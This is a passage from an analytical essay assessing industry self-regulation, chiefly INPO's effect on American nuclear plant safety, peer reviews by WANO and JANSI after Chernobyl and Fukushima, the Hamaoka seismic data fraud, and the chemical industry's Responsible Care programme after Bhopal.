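A hazard ratio of 0.51 means that the risk of an unplanned outage fell by about half. The 95% confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.56, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If a plant once had a 50% chance of running for 30 days without an unplanned outage, this reduction would raise that chance to about 70% (0.5^0.51).

The riskiest plants improved most. Of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident, 12 showed a statistically significant fall in risk by 1986–91, compared with only three of the 15 safest. No plant got significantly worse.

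Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, because very bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But very good results should then have become more ordinary too, and the best plants' results stayed about the same. Operators might also have cut scrams by letting reactors run through abnormal events that would once have stopped them. David and colleagues think this unlikely in the United States, because the NRC was watching plants more closely and from 1984 made them report every event that called on their safety systems. Some plants did avoid scrams because better instruments gave fewer false alarms, but that is a real gain, since an unnecessary scram still strains the plant.

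### How much of the improvement was INPO's?

INPO's then president, James Ellis, and its chairman emeritus, Zack Pate, told the oil spill commission in August 2010 that self-regulation had transformed nuclear safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. David and colleagues instead describe the reforms as led by the NRC. They also say they cannot determine from their results how much of the fall in risk came from the efforts of either the NRC or the utilities.

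They do give two reasons to think the reforms as a whole had a large effect. First, plants normally improve as their staff gain experience, but this improvement slows sharply after about ten years. Most of these plants were in or near their second decade when their improvement sped up, as one would expect if new training, maintenance and control rooms took several years to put in place. Second, the worst plants made large gains, and both INPO and the NRC had reason to concentrate on them.

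Neither reason distinguishes INPO's effect from the NRC's. The two organisations began their new programmes at about the same time, and both made reducing scrams an explicit goal. Every utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so there were no non-members to compare with members.

INPO's effect on training is hard to separate from the NRC's. American utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, and the number of training staff rose eightfold in ten years. David and colleagues' figures imply that outages from operator error at the 47 plants fell from about 49 a year to about 10. Outages from equipment failures fell proportionally less, from about 290 to about 100. INPO accredited the training, so it probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC had also demanded more training in its plan of action after the accident.

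The timing also does little to separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. Risk fell fastest after 1985, when the NRC was closing badly run plants for years at a time, which suggests that the threat of closure mattered. But INPO's members had strengthened its authority after its first five years, so its influence was probably growing then too.

Rust and Rothwell tried to infer the pressure on utilities from how they ran their reactors. In their model, an operator decides each month whether to run a reactor, stop it for maintenance or refuelling, or close it for good. They estimated the costs and profits that would make operators' actual decisions the most profitable ones. After Three Mile Island, utilities acted as if running a reactor imprudently had become much more expensive. Rust and Rothwell attribute the change to the NRC and to the state commissions that set electricity prices, which had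 become less willing to let utilities pass extra costs on to customers. However, their method cannot separate the effect of these regulators from anything else that made carelessness costly. A utility that feared a bad INPO grade, or a higher insurance premium because of one, would look the same in the data as a utility that feared the NRC.

With no plants outside INPO for comparison, researchers can simulate an industry without it. In 1998 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect on American plants and, according to Camacho, found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A simulation can show how such an effect could arise, for instance if lessons from one plant prevent breakdowns at others and leave their crews more time for maintenance. It can also show which assumptions matter most. But it cannot show what would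 have happened without INPO, because the result depends on how much influence the modeller assumes INPO has. A model with a weaker INPO and a stronger NRC might match the industry's history equally well.

Changes in the electricity business offer another explanation for later improvements. From the late 1990s, many states opened power generation to competition, and large companies bought plants from smaller utilities. An owner that sells power on an open market loses revenue whenever a reactor stops, and a company with many reactors can move good managers and methods between them. These changes came too late to explain the fall in outages by 1991, but they make it harder to credit INPO with improvements after that.

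There is some evidence that management, INPO's main concern, affects reactors' records. David and colleagues found that reactors on the same site under the same utility had similar records in ten of 11 cases, while similar reactors under different utilities often had very different ones. Most of the neighbouring reactors were also the same age and design, so management was probably not the only reason their records were similar.

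If management does matter, INPO had not made it uniformly good by the early 1990s. The gap between the best and worst plants had nearly halved, but the worst still had more than eight times the outage risk of the best. *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nichols, Marcus and colleagues, 1992), a draft study for the NRC, tested what predicted scrams, significant events, safety system failures and other measures. A plant's past record was the most consistent predictor, ahead of factors such as its utility's finances. Weak plants therefore tended to stay weak, despite pressure from INPO and the NRC.

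The statistics suggest that INPO was part of a set of reforms that probably made American plants safer, but nobody has measured how much INPO itself contributed. The two failures give a better idea of what it could do alone.

### Peach Bottom

INPO knew that Peach Bottom was in trouble more than two years before the NRC shut it down. The history is unusually well documented because Austin (1988), the president of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, sent the NRC a copy of a letter from INPO. Pate, then INPO's president, had written the 12-page letter to the company's board on 11 January 1988. He listed INPO's dealings with the company and attached extracts from INPO's evaluations.

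In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that performance at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant was declining. They told the company's top executives that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. Managers at the plant also believed that head office might overrule them if they enforced high standards. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, its lowest grade. A 5 is supposed to lead to a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept operating. In March 1986 its operators made errors with the control rods while starting up a reactor. Similar errors had already occurred at other plants, and the following month INPO's president, Zack Pate, met the company's chief executive to complain that the operators had not been trained on them.

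The company produced an improvement plan, and Austin wrote that it seemed to be working by the spring of 1986. INPO also saw some improvement when it evaluated the plant again in October, and it raised the grade to 4.

The NRC was also worried by then. In a June 1986 report it criticised the managers for being defensive and for failing to deal with the causes of their problems. That month it proposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of operator errors, which it blamed partly on complacency. The NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately in November.

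But neither body discovered the worst of the problem. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the control-room crews and make them more professional. The engineers saw serious misconduct and reported it to managers, then to the NRC when nothing changed. The NRC checked their account and ordered both reactors to shut down on 31 March 1987. The company's own investigation then heard allegations that nearly every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive on duty at some point in the preceding months. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

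This exposes a limit of peer evaluation. INPO had correctly identified a lack of discipline and poor supervision, but operators who know that evaluators are coming can stay awake during the visit. Only people who worked with the crews every night could see how they usually behaved.

Outage statistics would have helped even less. David and colleagues estimate that the risk of an unplanned outage at Peach Bottom's Unit 3 fell by almost half between 1976–79 and 1980–85. INPO's evaluators saw the plant getting worse, but these figures did not show it. The NRC's shutdown order would not have counted as a failure either, because David and colleagues classify outages imposed by regulators as planned.

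After the shutdown, INPO pressed for changes at the top of the company. At the chief executive's request, it set up a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the plant's recovery. The panel criticized the company for not accepting that its head office was responsible. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the recovery plan might well win the NRC's permission to restart, but that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. He expected any improvements to be short-lived.

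The NRC was not satisfied either. At a public meeting on 14 September, its chairman, Lando Zech, blamed sloppy management and said the plant would not reopen soon. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reports that a spokesman called it the strongest "tongue-lashing" he had ever heard Zech give. Later that month, INPO re-evaluated the plant and returned its rating to 5.

The executives continued to resist. In October they reorganised the company but left most of the same managers in charge. When INPO's team listed the problems that remained, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realised he had just reorganised. INPO had no legal right to see the records of the company's investigation into the sleeping operators, and in December the company refused to share them. It agreed only after Pate insisted.

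Pate's letter in January 1988 was much harsher. He called the situation at the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and complained that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at head office appeared to have been held responsible. He sent copies for every board member and asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's leaders. Austin wrote to the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", but accepted that senior management was at fault. He resigned five days later, on 3 February, according to the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

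INPO thus helped to bring down executives who had resisted it for three years. But by then the plant had been closed for nine months, which gave the board a strong reason to listen. INPO's warnings had not been enough while the reactors were earning money. The NRC could also punish people whom INPO could only criticise. In 1988 its senior official, Victor Stello, proposed penalties against the company and the individual members of the shift crews (Stello 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*).

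### Davis-Besse

INPO saw the problem at Peach Bottom but could not make the company fix it. At Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977, the danger was a hidden equipment fault.

The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and one of them had cracked and begun to leak. The acid ate a hole through the lid, which was over six inches thick. Only a thin stainless steel lining remained to hold in the pressure, which it was not designed to do. Workers found the hole on 5 March 2002, when the nozzle tipped over during a repair. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its cooling water.

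The industry and the regulator had considered this danger almost ten years earlier. Similar nozzles had cracked at the Bugey plant in France in 1991. In 1993 groups of American plant owners concluded that routine inspections would catch any leak before it did serious damage, and the NRC largely agreed. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, neither the industry nor the NRC properly checked that assumption. Tests had shown that acid from leaks too small for the plants' instruments to measure could eat through as much as four inches of steel a year, but few NRC staff knew about the tests.

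In 2001 a more dangerous kind of crack turned up at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. The NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring. The NRC prepared an order to shut the plant, then let it run until 16 February.

The corrosion was at least four years old when workers found the hole. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an NRC inspection team found evidence of it from 1998 and concluded that the utility had missed several chances to notice it. On INPO's usual schedule, its evaluators would have visited the plant at least once in those years, and probably twice. INPO's secrecy makes it hard to establish what they told FirstEnergy, but whatever they said did not lead anyone to the corrosion, which the company found during an inspection that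 the NRC had requested.

The failure also casts doubt on how well the industry learned from its own incidents, and improving that learning was one of the main reasons for founding INPO. Plants had reported leaks of this kind for more than 15 years, and corrosion from leaking coolant for more than 30. The NRC task force concluded that Davis-Besse had not used other plants' experience effectively. INPO can warn every plant, but it depends on each one to act on the warning.

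The NRC did little better. In April 2002 it announced that Davis-Besse was one of the country's best-performing plants. On the same day it reported that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than any event since Three Mile Island, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*. Working notes from the NRC's review record that its regional office saw Davis-Besse as a good performer, and that two and a half years passed between inspections of how the plant corrected its faults. The plant's good reputation may have led the NRC to look less closely, and the same could happen to INPO.

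INPO told utilities in a confidential report that Davis-Besse had put production ahead of safety, and warned that this could be a wider problem in the industry (Schaefer, 2002, *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*). Someone leaked the report to the *New York Times* in November 2002. The report was a serious admission from a body that had spent more than 20 years trying to put safety first. An INPO spokesman also told Schaefer that human failings had caused a growing share of plant problems in recent years.

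INPO later set out eight principles of safety culture, including putting safety first in decisions, encouraging a questioning attitude and constantly examining nuclear safety (Ellis, 2014). FirstEnergy had clearly fallen short of these at Davis-Besse. But INPO had already complained about Peach Bottom's culture in 1984, and evaluators cannot inspect attitudes the way they inspect equipment.

FirstEnergy proposed to install a leak detector that a dozen European and Canadian plants already used but no American plant did. The NRC said it would weigh the costs and benefits before requiring such detectors elsewhere. Its officials told Schaefer that INPO might press other utilities to adopt them. INPO can ask for more than the legal minimum without justifying a new rule, though a utility may find a request easier to refuse than a rule.

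### New reactor companies and fewer inspections

The NRC plans to make fewer plant inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, defends the plan by pointing to the industry's safety culture. The plan is part of a wider change at the agency, which, at the White House's direction, is cutting back oversight and putting more effort into licensing, Camacho reported in April 2026.

But many of the companies that want to build new reactors are not yet part of that culture. Nine are in the Department of Energy's pilot programme, which had a presidential target of sustaining a nuclear reaction by 4 July 2026. By April, only one of them, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's supplier programme. Oklo hoped to join, and Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part in INPO's programmes. The other four either did not reply or did not say whether they would.

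Some of their reasons are practical. INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors, and Aalo said that adapting them to small ones needed careful thought. Many developers still have only designs on paper. Scott Morris, the former NRC official, said that the start-ups want to make money and are more likely to regard INPO as red tape because they have never seen it improve a plant's reliability.

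INPO answers that an accident at any company would hurt them all, and that its help saves money. Jeff Place, one of its executives, said recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million. He acknowledged that the new designs differ from the plants INPO knows best, and said an advisory committee would let newcomers influence how INPO works with them. INPO could also help developers that plan to run their own reactors, since utilities have traditionally trained the operators. Eleven suppliers had joined by April, and Place said INPO was in contact with most of the leading companies in the field.

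The older plants' record only partly supports the argument about money. David and colleagues estimated that the 27 plants with significant improvements together saved $48 million a year on replacement power, or about $1.8 million each. But Rust and Rothwell calculated that existing plants lost more than 90% of their expected future profits after Three Mile Island, as regulation tightened and costs rose. INPO was not responsible for most of that loss, and its fees are small compared with the cost of running a large reactor. A start-up may still doubt that a small reactor would save as much, since it loses less revenue when it stops.

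Nieh's case for fewer inspections is also weaker for start-ups outside INPO than for the utilities. The utilities developed their safety culture over more than four decades, under pressure from both INPO and the NRC. The start-ups haven't had that pressure from either body, so the utilities' record is weak evidence of how they will behave.

Even for the utilities, fewer NRC inspections could make INPO less effective. If INPO found a plant run as badly as Peach Bottom and the owner ignored its warnings, the NRC could not close the plant on INPO's evaluation alone. It would need its own evidence, and fewer inspections would give it fewer chances to gather any.

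## Copies of INPO abroad after Chernobyl and Fukushima

INPO's influence depends partly on support from the American regulator, insurer and liability law. Operators elsewhere have copied its inspections without all of that support, first worldwide after Chernobyl and then in Japan after Fukushima.

### A worldwide association with few penalties

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, persuaded the world's nuclear operators that an accident at one plant would affect every plant. In May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). WANO (2019) lists two of INPO's leading figures among its heads. William Lee, who had led the group that designed INPO, was one of the first, and Zack Pate, who wrote the Peach Bottom letter, served from 1997 to 2002.

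Every company that runs a commercial reactor is a member of WANO. It has more than 120 members with over 430 reactors, according to INPO's *our history*. WANO has an office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and it is turning its Shanghai office into a fifth centre.

In WANO's peer reviews, as in INPO's evaluations, a team from outside the company judges the plant against written objectives. The first review took place in 1992 at Paks, in Hungary. Members share what they learn with one another rather than with the public. Even in its reforms after Fukushima, WANO defined transparency as sharing information within the membership (WANO, 2015).

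WANO's members share a reputation, as American utilities do, but WANO has few ways to penalise a member that neglects its plant. No world regulator can close a reactor. The Price-Anderson Act binds only American owners, so a European utility owes nothing under it if an Asian reactor melts down. WANO did not rate the plants it reviewed until 2014, so before then chief executives did not face the embarrassment of a low rating. 120 companies on several continents also cannot easily form the close community that 26 American utilities did. WANO (2017) still described a membership that "holds itself accountable" for its standards.

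Some members did not meet their basic obligations. By August 2011 WANO had reviewed every nuclear station in the world at least once, but 21 stations had missed its goal of a review every six years, and some had gone 10 to 13 years without one. INPO was then visiting American plants every two years. Felgate (2011), then WANO's managing director, also reported in his talk *Post-Fukushima WANO* that about 30 of the world's 440 or so reactors sent in no event reports, although WANO wanted one a year from each. Reviewers kept finding the same weaknesses on return visits. In 2010, 62% of the most important events were directly related to experience the industry had already recorded.

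These figures suggest, but do not prove, that peer evaluation is weaker without penalties. Felgate did not break them down by region, so they do not show whether American plants, which also answered to INPO, did better than the rest.

### What reviewers saw at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. According to TEPCO's 2013 reform plan, WANO and the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI), the Japanese industry's own body, had each conducted two peer reviews of the plant before the accident. WANO had also reviewed TEPCO's head office once.

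The reviewers' findings at TEPCO's plants mainly concerned operations, maintenance and radiation control. Fukushima Daiichi probably looked respectable in some of these areas. INPO (2012) describes well-maintained equipment and well-organised work spaces there on the morning of the disaster.

The fatal weakness was the design of TEPCO's older reactors, where a single flood could disable all the emergency power equipment. At its newer reactors, TEPCO had put the equipment for different safety systems in separate places, but many of its staff thought that rebuilding the older ones would cost too much. They had also had a warning in 1991, when seawater from a corroded pipe at Unit 1 flooded a room and disabled an emergency diesel generator.

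WANO's reviews did not cover this kind of decision. Felgate acknowledged that WANO had concentrated on preventing accidents and had paid less attention to limiting their effects. WANO added emergency preparedness, severe accident management, used fuel storage and plant design to the scope of its work only after Fukushima. Felgate asked his audience whether WANO had failed and whether the industry should have been better prepared. He listed earlier floods, storms and earthquakes at nuclear plants, including a tsunami at Madras in India in 2004.

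Other plants had gaps like Fukushima's. Six days after the tsunami, WANO told its members to check whether they could cope with floods, earthquakes and a loss of all power. The operators of every commercial reactor outside the two Fukushima plants replied. WANO's teams had already visited all of these stations. The most common gap, with 218 reports, was that equipment needed after an earthquake was not rated to survive one. Another 203 reports concerned emergency procedures that were missing, out of date or not yet in use.

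TEPCO's plan also reports that employees felt reviews and audits were constant and that the follow-up interfered with their normal work. They therefore tried to avoid findings instead of learning from them. If reviewers criticised radiation control, only the radiation staff took notice. TEPCO had good reason to sound contrite when it wrote this, but the problem is plausible, and more frequent reviews could make it worse.

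### WANO's reforms

In October 2011 WANO's members voted unanimously for reforms, which WANO divided into 12 projects. The main changes to its reviews were as follows.

| | Before Fukushima | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mainly the prevention of accidents | Also emergency preparedness, severe accidents, used fuel and some aspects of design |
| Frequency | A goal of every six years | Every four years, with a follow-up after two |
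| Rating | None | One for each plant reviewed since September 2014 |
| Head offices | Reviews of some companies | A review of every member, at first every six years |

WANO later announced that it and its members had completed all 12 projects, though this was its own assessment. Some of the changes are narrower than they sound. Nuclear Engineering International reported seven years after the Fukushima accident that WANO's teams now use information about a plant's design but do not evaluate the design or recommend changes to it. For example, a team could ask whether staff were ready for a flood in the generator room, but it would not recommend moving the generators.

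WANO's rating is meant to capture a plant's overall nuclear safety risk, and WANO describes it as independent feedback for chief executives. It puts less pressure on them than INPO's ranking, which exposes executives to their peers and affects their insurance premiums. A review of head office is also little guarantee of safety, since TEPCO had one before the Fukushima accident.

WANO now also collects data between visits, receiving about 60 indicators for each reactor every quarter, such as whether the maintenance backlog is growing, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. This should reveal a slow decline sooner than a visit every four years would, if the plants report honestly.

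Peer reviews can still find real problems. In 2015 a WANO team visited Ohi, a plant owned by Kansai Electric in Japan, where managers had been busy with work to meet the new safety rules. The team found that this work had weakened staff performance and the management of safety while the reactors were shut down. The managers then made changes, according to WANO's *Peer Review*. WANO chose this example to promote its reviews, but experienced visitors are well placed to notice this kind of fault.

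### Japan replaces its institute

In 1999, workers at a fuel-processing plant in Tokai, Japan, took an illegal shortcut with uranium and set off a nuclear reaction that killed two of them. In response, 36 companies in the country's nuclear industry formed the Nuclear Safety Network to review one another and promote a safety culture.

In the industry's next scandal, TEPCO admitted in 2002 that it had concealed problems found in its own inspections, after General Electric reported two cases. General Electric's engineers had also exposed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom. In both countries the information came from a contractor familiar with the plants, not from visiting peers.

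The scandal helped persuade the industry to create JANTI in 2005. JANTI absorbed the network, continued its peer reviews and developed industry standards. But its reviews did not lead TEPCO to correct the weaknesses at Fukushima Daiichi. When the industry replaced JANTI in November 2012, Makoto Yagi, who chaired the utilities' federation, spoke of "insufficient efforts in the past", according to World Nuclear News' *Japanese industry bolsters nuclear safety cooperation*.

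The Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI) replaced JANTI and was modeled on INPO. Its founders' main concerns suggest what they thought JANTI had lacked. They wanted technical judgments that operators could not influence, so only JANSI's chairman may approve them. They also wanted the heads of the utilities to take part. JANSI (2013) planned about four meetings a year, compared with INPO's one annual conference, at which the chairman would give recommendations directly to all the chief executives and ask them to commit to improvements. JANSI called this "peer pressure".

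JANSI had about 140 staff by April 2013. Its review teams spend about two weeks at a plant and return two years later. Between visits, a senior representative assigned to each plant follows its progress. Foreign experts, including executives from WANO and the French utility EDF, were to advise on JANSI's performance. By 2022 its chairman was William Webster, an American who had been a senior vice president of INPO.

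JANSI also began with severe accidents, which earlier reviews had neglected. It planned to compare Japanese plants' defences against them with those in Western countries and to recommend improvements. But its 2013 list of measures to make its work effective included neither plant grades nor insurance discounts, two of INPO's strongest sources of influence. Since September 2014, WANO's ratings have partly made up for the lack of grades, because any Japanese plant that hosts a WANO review receives a rating.

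### The fraud at Hamaoka

A long-running fraud at Chubu Electric, a utility in central Japan, suggests how much these arrangements could miss. Chubu's only nuclear plant, Hamaoka, is in an area where scientists expect a very large earthquake, and it has been shut since 2011. To restart two of the plant's reactors, Chubu had to convince the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), Japan's regulator, that it had correctly estimated the strongest shaking they might face.

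Chubu told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of simulated seismic waves and chosen the one closest to the average. But its employees first picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Suppose the simulations gave peaks between 600 and 1,000, with an average of 800. An employee who wanted a lower figure could choose a wave with a peak of 700, then find 19 more that averaged 700. Anyone who checked only those 20 waves would find the sums correct, since the fraud would show only in the simulations Chubu had left out.

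A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. It concluded that the falsification had begun by 2012 and that staff had felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. Whistleblowers raised the matter in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026).

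The NRA missed the fraud too. In September 2023 it broadly approved Chubu's estimate, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026). It learned of the fraud in February 2025 from a whistleblower, who used a reporting system set up under Japan's reactor law (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*). In November 2025 Chubu disclosed separate misconduct in the procedures for safety-related construction at the plant, and in December it confirmed the fraud.

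Once the NRA knew, it used powers that no group of peers has. In January 2026 it scrapped the review of the reactors, and it later inspected Chubu's records. The NRA found that Chubu had overwritten data after the investigation began, and the NRA's chairman said he suspected a cover-up, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). In September Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company said it would withdraw its applications.

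JANSI's reviews cover how a plant operates, the condition of its equipment and its safety culture, so it would be unfair to blame JANSI for failing to check the simulations. But Chubu's managers twice dismissed warnings about fraud, which shows that the company had a poor safety culture. Any reviews of Chubu during those years did not reveal that or lead the company to stop the fraud.

The case also complicates Rees's idea that nuclear companies behave well because they are hostages of each other. Japanese utilities had stronger proof than American ones that one company's accident can hurt the rest, since all of Japan's reactors had stopped within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. Only 15 had restarted by September 2026. But a long shutdown makes managers impatient to restart, and at Hamaoka that impatience seems to have encouraged the fraud.

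### Two reforms at once

Japan's experience cannot show how much JANSI has improved safety, because the government replaced the country's nuclear regulator with the NRA in September 2012, two months before JANSI opened. APLN's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* identifies the failure of the NRA's predecessors as one of the main causes of the Fukushima accident, so a better regulator might explain any improvement. Comparing emergency shutdowns before and after 2012 would not help much either, because most of the reactors were not running.

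Fukushima and Hamaoka are better evidence of what peer evaluation can detect. In both cases the danger came from assumptions about earthquakes or tsunamis, which visitors cannot check by watching people work. At Ohi the fault was in the plant's daily operation, and the visitors found it. These three cases are not a fair sample, because frauds make the news and most successful reviews stay confidential. But the hidden corrosion at Davis-Besse fits the same pattern.

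In an address titled *JANSI Annual Conference 2026 挨拶*, NRA commissioner Sugiyama (2026) doubted that peer review could be extended to the data in licence applications. Sugiyama was also reluctant to have the NRA assume that applicants might be lying, because its reviews depend on trust between the two sides. INPO defends its secrecy on similar grounds. Trust may well improve technical discussions, but it also makes determined fraud easier.

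Another industry body, the Atomic Energy Association (ATENA), founded in 2018, is trying to limit companies' discretion instead. In August 2026 it listed a standard process for estimating ground motion among its projects (ATENA, 2026). A fixed procedure would give staff less room to choose convenient waves, but someone would still have to check that they followed it.

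## Responsible Care after Bhopal and what it did to pollution and accidents

American chemical companies adopted common standards for safety and pollution in 1989 under a programme called Responsible Care. For more than a decade, members only had to report their own progress, whereas nuclear operators let visitors from other companies inspect their plants. Responsible Care's effects are easier to measure than INPO's because many chemical companies never joined. Researchers can compare members with similar non-members, using the toxic releases and serious accidents that both must report to the government.

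### Bhopal and the industry's reputation

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, put the death toll at 3,000 to 10,000, which makes the leak the deadliest industrial accident on record. The gas injured some 200,000 others, according to Gunningham (1994) in *Policing Pollution*.

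The disaster also hurt companies that had nothing to do with the plant. Insurers grew wary of any business that handled chemicals, even if its work posed no danger to the public. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In a 1990 poll that Gunningham cites, the public rated only the tobacco industry as less acceptable.

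A chemical company could do little alone to improve its reputation. In the early 1980s, Dow's Canadian subsidiary measured how opinion of it varied with distance from its plants. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, but those further away judged it by the reputation of the whole industry. Nash suggests in *Industry Codes of Practice* that this is because chemical companies mostly sell to other manufacturers, so the public hears about their accidents but rarely notices their products. Drug companies also make dangerous chemicals, but patients can feel the benefit.

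### From a page of good intentions to six codes

Responsible Care is older than Bhopal. The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote the first version in 1979 as a one-page, non-binding statement, according to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004). A dozen members signed it in 1983, but several others refused, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would use it to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care. In 1984, Bhopal and a poll showing widespread distrust of the industry led the association to make signing a condition of membership.

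The Canadians then turned the statement into six detailed codes. Experts from member companies drafted them, and a panel of 12 outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, sent each one back for an average of six or seven revisions.

Members of the American association, now the ACC, ratified their own version in October 1989. It also had six codes, with more than 100 management practices in total. One code covered emergency planning and relations with people living nearby. Three covered the plant: pollution prevention, employees' health and safety, and process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks. The other two made companies take some responsibility for how distributors carried their chemicals and how customers used them.

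The codes set out what a company should manage but not the results it should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

### Checks and penalties

Every ACC member had to adopt the codes and send in a yearly assessment of its own progress, signed by its chief executive. According to Nash, members at first had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only the consultant who added up the results knew how each company was doing.

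The ACC gradually applied more pressure. In 1996 it set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of slow companies to a board committee, whose members urged those companies to do more. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on some parts of the codes and circulate the ranking among them. This was closer to what utility executives face at INPO's annual conference, but chemical companies had no insurer like NEIL to raise their premiums for a low ranking.

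The ACC's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it said it had never done so. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nash reports, however, that some companies resigned under pressure to improve.

The Canadian association asked one member to leave for neglecting its duty to consult the public, but it did not automatically expel companies that broke the law. In 1995 Tioxide, a member, received the largest penalty Canada had ever imposed under federal environmental law. Moffet and colleagues explain that keeping an offender damages the programme's credibility, but expelling it means giving up any influence over a company whose next accident will still hurt everyone else.

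Outside checks came late and revealed little. From 1994, an American member could invite a team of chemical industry managers and local residents to review its management. The team checked, for instance, whether the company had a written plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. About half of the American members had had a review by July 2000. In Canada, nearly every member eventually had an outside review.

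Chemical distributors were much stricter with one another. In 1995 their association expelled three companies for refusing to submit their environmental policies to an outside checker, and it later expelled nine more for refusing inspections of their premises. They had a commercial reason to be strict. Responsible Care required manufacturers to audit their distributors, and a distributor with many suppliers faced a different audit from each. A single inspection that all the manufacturers trusted would spare it the repeated audits. Nash concludes that companies may find it easier to police their business partners than their competitors, because they can stop trading with a partner that falls short.

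Interviews at 16 medium-sized chemical companies in the mid-1990s suggest that Responsible Care changed how companies dealt with carriers and local people much more consistently than it changed what happened inside their plants. Some companies told researchers that the programme had changed how they thought about safety and pollution, while others had done little more than write down their existing practices. Yet all 16 had begun to audit the carriers that transported their chemicals, and nearly all had involved employees more in relations with local people.

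### Why falling emissions prove little

Canada's chemical trade association reported that its members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while increasing production. But Moffet and colleagues note that government reporting rules, legal limits and a separate voluntary programme had also pushed emissions down. For example, members cut chlorofluorocarbons by 94%, but the law restricted those chemicals.

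The American industry also made large cuts, reducing its total toxic emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, after adjusting for how poisonous each chemical is. That total includes companies outside Responsible Care, which had about two-thirds of the plants. A large fall among the ACC's members is therefore evidence for the programme only if it exceeds the fall at similar plants outside it. Injury rates should also be compared with those at similar plants, because comparing chemical workers with all factory workers mixes the effect of the programme with differences between the jobs.

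### Were members improving faster?

King and Lenox made the first large comparison of this kind, using the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of factories' toxic releases. Their data cover 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of these firms were members of Responsible Care at any one time after it began.

King and Lenox first added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more dangerous chemicals more weight. Each chemical's weight was one divided by the size, in pounds, of the smallest spill that a company must report to the government. That threshold is as little as one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for mild ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

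Large plants naturally emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a typical plant of each size would emit, separately for each year and each narrow branch of the industry:

expected emissions = *a* + *b*₁*s* + *b*₂*s*²,

where *s* is the size of the plant, measured by its employees. A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus this figure, put on a standard scale. A positive score means that the plant is dirtier than one would expect. A firm's score is the average across its plants, with larger plants counting for more, and its relative improvement is the fall in that score from one year to the next.

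Suppose a member's plant emits 100 units, the amount expected for such a plant, and cuts this to 80 the following year. If the expected amount also falls to 80, the plant's score stays at zero and shows no relative improvement. If the expected amount falls to 70, the score gets worse. The measure shows whether a firm is improving or worsening relative to its competitors, not whether it is clean.

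From 1990 to 1996, Responsible Care members' yearly relative improvement was 0.045 lower than that of comparable non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, at about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement.

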